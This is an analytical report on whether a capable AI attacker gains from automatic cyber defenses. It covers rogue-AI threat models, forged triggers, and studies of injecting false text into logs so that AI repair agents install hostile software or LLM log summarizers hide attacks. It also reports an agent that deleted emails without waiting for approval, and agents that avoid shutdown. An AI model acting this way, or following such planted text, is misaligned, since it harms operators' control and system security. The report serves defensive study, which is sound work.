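# Whether a highly capable AI attacker gains disproportionately from triggerable defenses

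## Automatic defenses and the argument that depends on them

A triggerable defense acts automatically when it detects a condition that its owner set beforehand. The condition is the trigger, and the action is the response. For example, a website might lock an account for half an hour after five wrong password attempts. The fifth wrong attempt is the trigger, the lock is the response, and nobody at the company reviews the case before the lock takes effect.

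Company networks use a more drastic version of the same defense. Software on each laptop monitors for behavior typical of a malicious program, such as one process encrypting thousands of files within a minute, and disconnects the laptop from the network when it detects that behavior. This keeps an infection from spreading to other machines. The user loses a morning's work and calls the help desk, where a technician then checks whether there was any infection.

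A newer case is the AI agent (a language model with tools that let it act on a computer) that maintains a server. When an alert shows that a website has stopped responding, the agent reads the logs, then restarts a program or undoes the last update. The trigger is fixed, but the agent chooses the response, so the operator has to authorize a range of actions in advance, and the agent may not stay within that range. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who heads alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for her approval. According to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026), it went ahead without approval and erased several hundred emails. Telling it to stop by phone had no effect, and she had to reach her computer and kill the process.

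Security staff normally see an alert, judge it and then act. With pre-delegation, people decide in advance what the machine will do in a whole class of cases, and no one approves the individual response. This removes the wait for a human decision. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an average of about 48 minutes for an intruder to get from the first compromised machine to the second, and an analyst with a long queue of alerts can easily take that long to respond. Pre-delegation also removes the person who might have noticed that a computer flagged as infected was running the payroll. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the rule misfires and how much harm each misfire does.

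### The balance-of-power argument

Much more hangs on these rules once the intruder is a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and operators and outside their control. Some people think the world can live with a few of these, roughly as it lives with criminals, because other AI systems will keep them in check. Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

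1. Many capable AI systems will exist, under different owners, with no single one far ahead of the rest.
2. Most resources (computing power, money, factories, legal authority) will sit with systems that are aligned, in the sense that they do what their owners intend, or that at least obey the law.
3. Those systems can detect a rogue AI and stop it.
4. They can do so in time only if people have authorized some of the responses in advance, because a rogue AI acts faster than people can approve anything.

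If all four hold, a rogue AI loses, provided that the pre-delegated responses work as their owners meant them to.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, illustrates the optimism behind the first three premises. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a single AI ends up in control and in 2030 kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters into buildings. He guesses that cleaner air cuts the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning to the infected by 3 and a mild boost to the immune system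 by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of about 18, enough to stop even measles. He expects software developers to find bugs with AI before release, and he wants each person to have a slightly weaker AI on their own side to defend against persuasion. He grants that all of this fails if one actor gets very far ahead.

Buterin's text does not include the premise about advance authorization, and his argument depends on it little because many of the defenses he proposes need no trigger. An air filter cleans the air whether or not anyone attacks, and a program without the bug is safe without having to respond to an attack. He calls this arming the sheep with armor instead of hunting the wolves, and part of his reason is that a powerful AI could subvert top-down defenses and use them for offense. So a leading optimist already shares the worry about defenses that someone else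 can control. A few of his proposals do rely on a trigger, such as a pipeline that goes from the discovery of a new pathogen straight to instructions for people's immune systems.

Kokotajlo disagrees with him on this point. In comments under his repost of the essay, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since body armor for everybody isn't feasible, and he wants to choose between the two approaches case by case. I think he is right in general, because some targets can be hardened and others can't.

 

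The more a society relies on catching wolves, the more it relies on detection and fast response, and so on triggers.

Other commenters on the same page question the earlier premises. Abram Demski thinks Buterin's argument needs a far more multipolar world than *AI 2027* projects, and doubts that even hundreds of AI companies would produce one, because they would all train on similar data with similar methods. Kokotajlo asks what happens if the only superintelligent systems are misaligned, since they would build the defensive technology themselves and sabotage whatever mattered. Lukas Finnveden expects several misaligned systems to cooperate and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson is more hopeful, suggesting that one misaligned faction might inform on the others in exchange for a deal with humans. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind would lose, but Davidson thinks six months is tolerable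 because new physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. Steven Byrnes and researchers at RAND have also worked on how large a gap defenders can survive.

None of these people has data on superintelligent systems, and the disagreement is mostly about how concentrated AI development will be.

### What the law allows each side

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) bases much of its analysis on the claim that obeying the law is a handicap in a fight. The owners of a defensive AI that does what they intend are legally liable, so in practice it cannot act outside the law. A rogue AI can spread to any server it manages to hack, and it can manipulate people into helping it or hire them with stolen money. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has put his hopes in "good AI" that stops bad AI, but Otto and SammyDMartin suspect that the law may prevent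 this.

They also list advantages that only the defender has: lawful money and staff, open channels of communication, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. These matter a lot in a long contest but less in the first hour, when nobody has yet convinced the authorities that anything is wrong.

How much a defender may do depends on its legal form. Otto and SammyDMartin distinguish five forms: a private security company, a police force, an army, a secret service and a sovereign that runs the state. The company may have few legal options beyond its clients' servers. The police can act only inside their territory and only after somebody breaks a law. An army or secret service that acts abroad risks escalation.

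Most triggerable defenses open to an ordinary company act on its own property, such as isolating a machine or locking a user's account, so the company bears most of the harm when a response is a mistake. The line between legal and illegal conduct also works a bit like a trigger, since an attacker that knows where it lies can stay on the permitted side. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that a police AI would be no help against a system that gained power purely by lawful manipulation. They doubt the premise about resources on similar grounds, because law-abiding AIs can occupy only the lawful parts of the economy, which leaves theft open to others, and because a takeover may need only a small economic footprint.

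The handicap could change. In Just Security, a law and policy journal, a member of IAPS concludes from a US government memo that the administration is probably open to private firms running AI-based cyber operations on its behalf. Others want tighter rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* supports stronger AI in cyber defense but also calls for risk-tiered approval and meaningful human control for high-risk uses, including cyber operations. These requirements are hard to reconcile with authorizing the most drastic responses in advance.

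Otto and SammyDMartin's own worked example relies on people to respond. A fictional logistics AI, LogiCore-7, passes its safety tests and then quietly copies itself into neighboring systems. Monitoring software flags odd encrypted traffic and unusual computing use, a crisis center weighs the options, and human operators isolate the servers before the AI can consolidate its access. This is reasonable for a patient intruder, but one that needed only twenty minutes would finish before the crisis center had decided what to do.

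### The attacker in question

IAPS describes an intruder that would not be patient, which it calls a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent". Such an agent must be able to carry out multi-stage attacks against well-defended networks, over weeks or longer, without human supervision. It must also keep itself going by finding computing power and money, coordinating its own copies, avoiding shutdown and adapting when defenders respond. IAPS sets the minimum skill at the level of a criminal syndicate that puts ten experienced hackers and up to $1 million into one operation over several months. This is close to this report's definition of a highly capable AI attacker, which is an AI system that plans and runs attacks by itself at or above the level of expert human teams.

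Such a system could start as somebody's weapon and end up as nobody's. IAPS describes three ways for operators to lose control:

- Misalignment, where the agent departs from its operator's goals. The example IAPS gives is an agent aimed at another country's army that gets into civilian computers and knocks hospitals offline.
- Adversarial exploitation, where an enemy gets into the command channel and redirects the agent.
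- Multi-agent failure, where many agents that each work as designed produce something together that no one planned.

To last, an escaped agent would need access to its own weights (the files of numbers that make up the model) and a way to pay for computers. IAPS does not expect early systems to manage this. It cites 2025 tests in which agents could rent cloud machines but failed completely at customer identity checks.

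By extending two trends, IAPS estimates that this will happen between 2028 and 2030. METR, which tests AI models, measures the longest software task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 6 hours 34 minutes. IAPS sets the requirement at a working month, about 192 hours, which is 4.9 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, models would reach it in late 2028. The UK AI Security Institute's figure for hacking tasks was 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025, with a doubling time of eight months, so the same calculation gives spring 2030.

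IAPS calls this a sketch, and different assumptions can easily move the dates later or earlier. If a campaign needs six months of work instead of one, the window moves to between 2030 and early 2032. If its steps must succeed much more than half the time, the starting task length is also lower, since GPT-5.2's is 55 minutes at 80% reliability. Using a doubling time of four months in both calculations instead puts both dates in the second half of 2027.

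Events since then favor the early end, at least for the hacking half of the definition. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, independently found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes a jump in automated attack capability, though it expects the attacks to mainly exploit neglected security. Il Foglio reports that in early July an actor with suspected links to China sent twelve waves of agents against Taiwan's government systems, mapping 21 connected systems and compromising 85 accounts. Sharma (2026), in *From chatbots to hackers*, counts about 700 OpenAI test agents in the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but notes that the laboratory incidents of 2026 were not cases of AI systems independently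 launching attacks in the wild.

There is much less evidence for the half about self-sufficiency. The Taiwan campaign had a human operator, and the Hugging Face agents ran on OpenAI's computers. No case here shows a system that funds itself and survives weeks of attempts to shut it down, and by IAPS's own reasoning, the full attacker will exist only once the slowest of its abilities has developed. Experts quoted in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) think established security controls can largely contain the threat. Still, a defender who plans for 2030 is probably planning too late, because a human operator can make up for an AI's lack of self-sufficiency.

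### A rule without judgment

Automatic rules do damage even with no enemy around. In 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software identified a core Windows file as a virus, and customers' machines restarted over and over. That was a false alarm, a trigger set off by harmless activity. An attacker can do better than wait for luck, because a rule that acts without judgment does the same thing every time its condition appears. Someone can therefore predict it, test it and set it off. The possible advantages are these:

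- Evasion: the attacker works in a way that never meets the condition, for instance by staying just under a threshold.
- Forged triggers: the attacker meets the condition on purpose, so that the response hurts the defender or a third party. Typing wrong passwords into a stranger's account until the site locks the stranger out is the simplest version.
- Prediction: the attacker knows the rule, or works it out, and plans around what the response will do.
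- Probing: the attacker takes small actions just to see how the defense reacts, possibly with many copies at once.
- Speed: the attacker finishes before the response takes effect, or sets off responses faster than people can review and undo them.

Human criminals can already do all of these things, and companies keep their lockouts and isolation rules anyway. A response that attackers can abuse is a net liability only if it leaves the defender worse off than the baseline, in which the response is switched off and everything else is unchanged. The attacker gains disproportionately if it benefits from the response being on and that benefit grows as the attacker becomes more capable. A response could be a net liability against an unskilled attacker, and it could remain worth having against a very capable AI that sometimes abuses it.

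## When an automatic response is worth having

Take the company whose software cuts suspicious laptops off the network. The yearly value of that response is the harm it averts, minus the damage from false alarms, minus the damage from forged triggers:

V = S × h − (F + G) × d

S is the number of attacks the response stops in a year, and h is the harm each stop prevents. F is the number of false alarms, G is the number of forged triggers, and d is the damage the response does each time it hits something harmless. V is measured relative to the baseline, so when V = 0 the company would do equally well with the response switched off.

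F depends on the rule and on ordinary bad luck, but the attacker chooses G. It forges a trigger when the gain outweighs the effort and risk, including the work of finding out what sets off the response, the computing time, and the chance that investigators trace the forgery back. The gain can differ a lot from d. For example, an extortionist who locks out a shop's customers may collect much less than the shop loses.

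### An invented year

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company faces 100 attacks a year, each doing 10 units of harm if it succeeds, where a unit could be a thousand dollars. An automatic response stops 60 of them, which saves 600 units. It also fires 200 times at harmless activity, at a cost of 0.5 units each time, or 100 units in total. The response therefore has a net value of 500 units a year.

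| Case | Attacks stopped | False alarms | Forged triggers | Damage per needless response | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attackers | 60 | 200 | 0 | 0.5 | +500 |
| Attackers evade the trigger | 10 | 200 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attackers evade and forge | 10 | 200 | 400 | 0.5 | −200 |
| The same, with a milder response | 10 | 200 | 400 | 0.1 | +40 |

At these prices, one real stop saves as much as 20 needless responses cost. When evasion leaves 10 stops against 200 false alarms, the company breaks even. The 400 forged triggers raise the ratio to 60 needless responses per stop, so the company loses money. With a milder response, such as asking for a second proof of identity instead of disconnecting the laptop, one stop saves as much as 100 needless responses cost. The milder response may stop fewer attacks, but here it needs to stop only six a year to break even.

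The gap between 10 and 0.5 has some support. Mitrokotsa, Dimitrakakis and Douligeris (2008), in *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification*, take it as given that a false alarm costs significantly less than a missed attack. But they mean an alarm that somebody reads, and acting on a false alarm costs more than reading it. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, noted that many commercial detectors of the time had no automatic response because they raised so many false alarms. Few companies could fill in the formula exactly. *Survivor* (2019) describes an intrusion response system that attaches an availability cost to every response but grades it in words such as "low" and "high", on the assumption that owners lack accurate asset values and records of past intrusions.

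An attacker that only evades can at most reduce the number of stops to zero. The company then gets nothing from the response and loses 100 units a year to false alarms. Losses from forged triggers are bounded only if something outside the attacker's control limits the damage, such as a response cap, which fixes how many responses can occur in a period. Without such a limit, 4,000 forged triggers do 2,000 units of damage, twice what all 100 attacks would do if nothing stopped them.

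Reducing the damage per response can also reduce the number of forgeries. Suppose the attacker's gain from each forged trigger is half the damage it does, and each one takes resources worth 0.1 to produce. At 0.5 damage the attacker gains 0.25 and forges as often as it can. At 0.1 damage it gains 0.05, less than the resources each forgery takes, so it stops. The yearly value is then +80 instead of +40. An attacker that wants the disruption for its own sake would keep forging.

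### When the number of attacks changes

The floor under evasion holds only if the company faces the same 100 attacks with the response on as with it off. In *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005) modeled how hackers react to a detector and found that it can leave a firm worse off than having none. The firm benefits only if the detection rate exceeds a critical value, which depends on the hacker's benefits and costs. The benefit comes from deterring hackers, and a detector below the critical value encourages them to attack.

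In Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu's 2007 model, a hacker gains μ from an intrusion and incurs a penalty β if the firm detects it. If the chance of detection is p, the expected gain is μ − pβ, so hacking is worthwhile while p is below μ/β. A hacker who stands to gain 30 and risks a penalty of 100 stays away once the chance of detection passes 30%.

A rogue AI may be hard to deter because it could lose no more than a rented server and one copy of itself when a defender catches it. If the penalty is only as large as the gain, the ratio of gain to penalty (μ/β) is 1, and hacking is worthwhile unless detection is certain. Much of the benefit that Cavusoglu and colleagues found would probably disappear against such an attacker, and what remained would come from the attacks that the response stops.

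They also found that a firm is never worse off for having a detector that it configures optimally. This is expected, since the firm can always set the detector never to raise an alarm. But the best setting depends on who is attacking, and a firm that has never faced a highly capable AI attacker doesn't know the best setting for one.

A related weakness of the invented year is that it takes the number of attacks and stops as given. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared this kind of accounting, which treats the probability of an attack as fixed, with a game in which hackers react to the detector's settings. Firms usually paid less with the game, because the fixed-probability method often made the detector too strict or too lax. But using the game requires estimating what each hacker stands to gain and lose, which is harder than estimating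 the probability of an attack.

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's preferences can still plan for evasion by assuming the most damaging attack. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) sets a limit on damage, then finds the thresholds that minimize losses from false alarms and threshold changes while keeping every possible attack within that limit. It repeats this for different limits to find the one with the lowest total loss. The calculation allows for an attacker that responds to the thresholds as well as it can, but it does not account for forged triggers.

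### What it takes for a response to help the attacker

Arguments about AI attackers often fail to distinguish three claims: that stronger attackers do better in general, that a response loses its usefulness against them, and that the response helps them. Telling these claims apart requires comparing attackers of different strength, each with the response on and with it off. This table shows what each attacker gains in a year, again using invented amounts.

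| Attacker | Gain, response off | Gain, response on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Expert team | 100 | 98 | −2 |
| Highly capable AI | 300 | 320 | +20 |
| More capable AI | 500 | 580 | +80 |

Stronger attackers gain more even with the response off, so their larger gains alone are not a reason to remove it. The response reduces the amateur's gain by 8 units and the expert team's by only 2, so it becomes less useful as attackers get stronger. That decline alone leaves the owner worse off by at most the harm from false alarms. The response can become a serious net liability only when attackers gain more with it on than off, as the two AI systems do.

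The two AI systems gain disproportionately, because the difference rises from +20 to +80 as capability grows. A company that always keeps its response on sees only the middle column of gains, which rises from 12 to 580. It could easily conclude that the response has backfired, although most of that rise would have happened anyway. To measure the response's own effect, the company would need to use a test network or switch the response off on some randomly chosen machines.

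A response can also be worth keeping when one attacker profits from it. Suppose the 100 ordinary attacks of the invented year continue, and a highly capable AI also attacks, setting off the response only on purpose. It forges 400 triggers, and the company loses 200 units as a result. The response's yearly value falls from +500 to +300, so the company should still leave it on.

### Two costs that are easy to miss

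Every response reveals to the attacker that it has been detected. When the software disconnects one laptop, an intruder that also controls five others learns that its behavior on the first gave it away, and it can change its method on the rest or act faster. A security team that had watched quietly might have found all six. An attacker made of many copies can share the lesson with all of them, so the defense stops fewer attacks later. Revealing the detection matters little when an attack is fast and destructive, because there is no time to watch quietly.

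The other loss arises when defenders drop protections because they trust the response. V leaves this out because its baseline holds everything else unchanged. Suppose the company ends its night shift after installing the response, and the night shift would have caught 15 of the 90 attacks that now get past the trigger. Those 15 attacks do 150 units of harm. Not counting the wages saved, the company is 150 units worse off than before, even if nobody forges a trigger. The floor under evasion therefore no longer holds once the owner relaxes another protection.

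Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu show that the best setting for a firewall, which filters traffic at the edge of a network, is looser when the firm also runs a detector, because the detector deters people who get in from abusing their access. The danger is that a new attacker gets past the detector while the firewall is still set loosely. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu also found that a badly configured firewall and a badly configured detector can each help a firm on its own but be worth less together than one of them alone.

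### Intrusion response as a question of timing

The defender must also decide when to respond, which the yearly sum leaves out. Acting early risks cutting off customers for no reason, while acting late gives the intruder more time. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) treats this as an optimal stopping problem for both sides, in which each chooses the best moment to act as information arrives bit by bit. The attacker decides when to start an intrusion and when to break it off. The defender decides when to take each of seven defensive actions, which it must use in order. It begins by revoking user certificates, then blocks suspicious addresses, then drops more and more of the traffic that sets off alerts. The last action closes the gateway to everyone, including customers.

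The defender sees only a weighted count of alerts in each 30-second step. From these it calculates a belief b, the probability that an intrusion is under way. The attacker sees everything, including the alerts, the defender's past actions and how many actions remain. The payoffs are:

- An action during an intrusion earns the defender 20/l, where l is the number of actions it has left.
- An action with no intrusion under way costs it 2/l.
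- Each step of an intrusion in which it does nothing costs it 1.

Whatever one side gains, the other loses.

A defender looking only one step ahead should act when b × 20/l − (1 − b) × 2/l is greater than −b, which simplifies to b > 2/(22 + l). The threshold belief is about 7% with all seven actions left and about 9% with one left. The full solution also accounts for the value of saving an action for later, but it still has a single threshold, because acting becomes more attractive compared with waiting as b rises.

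Hammar and Stadler prove that, against any fixed attacker strategy, the defender has a best reply of this kind, with thresholds that don't fall as it uses up its actions. The proof assumes that higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion, which held almost everywhere in their measurements from 23,000 steps. The attacker's best reply also has thresholds if the defender never becomes less likely to act as its belief that there is an intrusion rises, and always acts when it is certain. The attacker starts only if the defender is unlikely enough to act, and stops when the defender becomes too likely to act.

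Each side's best rule depends on the other's, so the two sides learned together over 500 rounds. In every round, each side worked out a good reply to the mix of strategies the other had used so far. The learned rules then ran on an emulation, a working copy of a network with 31 devices, simulated customers and real attack commands. Two fixed rules served as comparisons. One acted at any alert, and the other acted once Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, had dropped 100 packets of data.

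Both fixed rules did worse as the attacker adapted, while the learned rule improved. The average intrusion lasted two steps (about a minute) under the learned rule and three under the Snort rule. The any-alert rule kept intrusions close to zero length, but only because it tended to use up all seven actions before an intrusion began, and it blocked the most customer traffic. The Snort rule blocked slightly less customer traffic than the learned rule but failed to stop the intrusion.

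This is decent evidence that a defender who expects the attacker to adapt does better than one who sets a rule and leaves it unchanged. It doesn't show how much a response is worth, because the comparison doesn't include a defender who never responds. The attacker also knows more than any real intruder would, yet it chooses only when to start and stop, and its commands are picked at random from a fixed list. A highly capable AI attacker would choose its methods as well.

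*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that both sides understand the game correctly. It gives the example of NotPetya, 2017 malware that was designed to destroy but that many organizations first treated as ordinary ransomware, which delayed effective responses. In the newer model, each side holds a guess about the game and revises it as evidence comes in. Harm grows with the number of compromised servers, and the defender's one response restores all of them but interrupts service. On an emulated network of 64 servers, the method blocked a larger share of attack attempts than Snort and served more customer requests. The proof that threshold rules are best applies only to a network with one server.

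Neither model includes forged triggers. In the 2023 game, the alerts depend only on whether an intrusion is under way, so the attacker cannot raise the count without intruding. The payoffs still give an idea of how much forged triggers could hurt the defender. A defender tricked into wasting all seven actions would lose 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7), or about 5.2 units, roughly what it would lose by ignoring an intrusion for five steps. This loss is small and bounded because the game allows only seven actions and ends when the gateway closes. A real company with a closed gateway would keep losing business until someone reopened it.

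In the model, the defender's expected result is worst when it puts the probability of an intrusion at around 25%. Hammar and Stadler explain that the attacker wants the defender unsure, but not so suspicious that it uses all its actions before the attack starts. An attacker who could also forge alerts could raise or lower the defender's estimate at will. In his doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), Hammar warns that response strategies computed this way are vulnerable to small manipulations of their input, and he leaves the problem for future work. He also expects that people will have to handle some incidents, because not every response can be fully automated.

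## Attacks that set off a defense on purpose

The attacker in Hammar and Stadler's game cannot raise the alert count without intruding. A real attacker often can, because defenses act on records that strangers partly write. A website's login records might include the time, the username and the browser's description of itself. The time comes from the company's clock, but the visitor types the username and can put any text in the browser description. An employee who forgets a password leaves much the same entry as somebody pretending to be that employee. The company still needs to record what strangers send, because failed and malformed requests are among the main traces of real attacks.

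People set off defenses on purpose long before AI. Around 2001, tools named Stick and Snot sent traffic that matched the rules of the Snort intrusion detector, which then raised floods of false alerts. If a company automatically blocked any address that appeared in an alert, an attacker could forge a business partner's address on the traffic, and the company would block its partner. Locking someone out of an account was even easier. A bidder in an online auction could enter wrong passwords for a rival's account just before the close, and the site would lock the rival out until the auction ended.

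These forgers could choose when a response happened and whom it hit, but the owner had chosen the action in advance. If an AI agent chooses the action, a forger may be able to influence that too.

### False evidence for a repair agent

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (AIOps is short for AI for IT operations), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this on agents that diagnose and repair faults in online services. Such an agent submits a fix, which a person or a second agent carries out.

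The attacker in their tests was an outsider with access only to the public website. It had no password and didn't know which model the agent ran on or which requests the system recorded. Earlier attacks on automated defenders, by Molina-Markham and colleagues and by Burbano and colleagues, assumed an intruder who was already inside and could alter the records directly.

The attacker forges the trigger by sending a burst of failing requests, which sets off the alert. Some of the resulting error records contain text the attacker chose. This text gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and suggests a fix that would weaken the system. On one test service, 120 requests left 29 records containing the attacker's text.

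The tests covered three sample services: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. There were two agent designs (ReAct, and Flash, which adds supervision of the agent's steps and lessons from past failures) and two models from OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker had one of three aims:

- to make the agent install software from a source the attacker controls
- to make it return to an old version with known security holes
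- to make it weaken a security setting

The researchers ran every combination five times, for 180 trials in total. The alert fired when there were more than 100 errors in a minute. A trial counted as a success if the agent submitted the attacker's fix within 35 steps. Another model judged whether the fix matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

The attack succeeded in 90% of trials:

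| Service | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Social network | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Online shop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Hotel booking | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The hotel site was the hardest target because outsiders could influence only its records of requested web addresses, and the encoding of those addresses garbled their text. GPT-4.1 was better at noticing that such entries looked wrong. The shop kept more records that outsiders couldn't influence, so its agent was less likely to read a forged one. The agent's design made little difference (91% for ReAct and 89% for Flash).

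The researchers also varied the trigger, using Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that had resisted the attack best. The attack worked in all 10 trials when failed logins triggered the alert, and in 11 of 15 when the agent ran on a schedule with no alert. So making the alert harder to set off wouldn't solve the problem.

Requiring a person to approve each fix may not solve the problem either. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had never mentioned, and included it in the false diagnosis. Details like that make a bad fix look well researched. The tests counted the fixes that agents submitted, not how many a human engineer would have approved.

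General filters against prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads) missed most of the forged entries. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none, and DataSentinel, a research tool, flagged 15%. Yet the agents resisted ordinary prompt injection. The researchers tried ten stock phrases on the easiest target, and none worked. Three told the model to ignore its instructions or safety rules, and the rest used a pretext, such as research for a novel or a role-playing game. The agent recognized an attack in 54% of those runs. The filters look for text that pulls a model away from its task, but the forged entries supplied false facts about the task without changing it.

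Pasquini and colleagues' own defense, AIOpsShield, did stop all of their attacks when they repeated them against it. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends a harmless marker through every public entry point and checks where it appears in the records, to find which fields strangers can write to. AIOpsShield then replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, such as a numbered username, before the agent reads them. The agent still solved 17 of 36 ordinary repair tasks with the shield, compared with 18 without it.

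Each test let only one side adapt. The 90% rate was measured against a defender who didn't know about the attack, and the 0% rate against an attacker who repeated the old attack after the shield was in place. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage in the next round, because it can read its own source code and find the open fields first. That seems right for a small service with a careful owner. They concede that the shield can miss a field, and that it doesn't help if the attacker corrupts the agent's tools.

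The tested models are also old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Newer models may resist better, as GPT-4.1 did compared with GPT-4o, but attackers can also use models newer than GPT-4.1, which wrote the forged text in these tests.

The shield also removes only text written by outsiders. An attacker can still cause a hundred errors in a minute, start the agent at will and have it read an accurate count of the errors the attacker caused. In one of the runs with stock phrases, the agent sensibly proposed limiting requests from suspicious addresses. If the attacker shares an address with ordinary customers, as people on one mobile network often do, that limit slows the customers too.

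The main change to the value formula is in d, the damage per needless response. A forged trigger that disconnects a laptop wastes a morning, but one that makes an agent install hostile software can compromise the whole system, so a few successful attacks could outweigh the benefit of a year of good repairs. Restricting what the agent may do lowers that damage regardless of what the records contain.

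### Manipulated security logs

Companies also use language models to read security logs and tell analysts what is happening. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether an intruder could hide its attack by writing text into those logs. This is evasion, but it exploits the same weakness as a forged trigger.

The experiment used 200 artificial log entries for each condition, 120 of them malicious, with misleading text added to the malicious ones. The model, GPT-4o mini, had to label each entry, summarize it or recommend a response. The misleading text took four forms: a plain order to ignore instructions, a false claim of authority, an imitation of the log's structure that made it seem to end in a verdict of harmless, and an order disguised as encoded data. The three tasks, four kinds of text and four levels of defense gave 48 conditions.

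The plain orders and the fake encoding almost never worked. The false claims of authority and the imitated structure often did, so an average over all four kinds is misleading. An attacker with any sense would use whichever works best:

| Defense | Average, all attacks | Best attack on labels | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
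| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 17% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields and a keyword filter | 13% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked fields and a fixed set of answers | 12% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The fixed set of answers is the strongest defense on average, but the keyword filter does about as well or better against the best attack on each task. Pandey and Bhujang put the margin of error at 7 to 9 percentage points for the main results, so the small gaps could be due to chance, but the 96% for undefended summaries is not. In those summaries the model left the attack out or played it down and hardly ever called it harmless outright, so a monitor that searched only for "benign" would have missed nearly all of these cases.

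The model could not take any action, the logs were artificial, and the attacker could not try again after seeing a result. No one added text to harmless entries to make them look dangerous, so the rates don't show how easily an outsider could forge an alarm this way. A model misled by an outsider's note that an attack is harmless would probably also be misled by a note that a harmless visitor is an attacker.

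Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from older research results. It predicted that plain orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended labeler, but the real rate was 0%. Success rates from 2024 and 2025 models are therefore a poor guide to exact rates today and could be too high or too low.

### Distorted measurements

Some defenses read only numbers, such as traffic volumes and counts of running programs. Inserted text has no effect on them, but an intruder can distort the numbers. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) defines such an attacker, called Shadow-Jitter. It controls some of the measurement channels and can, within fixed limits, shift their values, delay or replay them, and add false data to the history from which the defense learns. Its purpose is to make harmless activity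 look like an attack, so that the defense overreacts.

The defense learns from past data which events normally cause which others, and uses this to restrict the order of its actions. It must gather evidence between a first alert and a drastic response. Two decision programs then assess each case. One has learned to stop threats, and the other to oppose disruptive actions that lack evidence. If they disagree too much, the case goes to a person.

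On CICIoT2023, a public data set of traffic from internet-connected devices, this system had a false-positive rate of 1.8%, compared with 11.2%, 9.7% and 8.4% for three existing detectors. It still caught 96.1% of the attacks. These are good figures, but they come from recorded traffic, where no attacker can study the defense and respond to it.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that manipulation can raise the rate of needless disruptive actions by at most the total variation distance between ordinary and manipulated data. This distance is the largest amount by which the probability of any one event differs between the two. If it is 0.05, a rate of 1.8% can rise to at most 6.8%.

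A small change in the measurements can produce a large distance. If a quiet machine always makes exactly 100 connections a minute and the attacker turns this into 101, the probability of exactly 100 connections falls from 1 to 0, so the distance is 1 and the limit rules out nothing. Real traffic varies more than this, which helps the defender, but capping the size of each distortion doesn't by itself cap the harm.

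### Retaliation against the wrong party

So far a forged trigger has mostly hurt the owner of the defense. If the response reaches outside the owner's network, for instance by disabling the servers an attack seems to come from, the forger can aim it at somebody else. States face the same problem. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers, but the US and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence.

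*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several potential attackers facing one defender. After an attack, the defender gets an unreliable signal about who did it, and it wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. Each potential attacker weighs its gain from attacking against the risk of retaliation.

When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others can become safer from retaliation. Suppose A and B attack equally often, and the signal names the right culprit 80% of the time. When it names B, the defender can be 80% sure that B is guilty. If A starts attacking three times as often, that probability falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 3 × 0.2), or 57%, because more of the signals naming B now come from A's attacks. A defender that retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure will then no longer retaliate against B.

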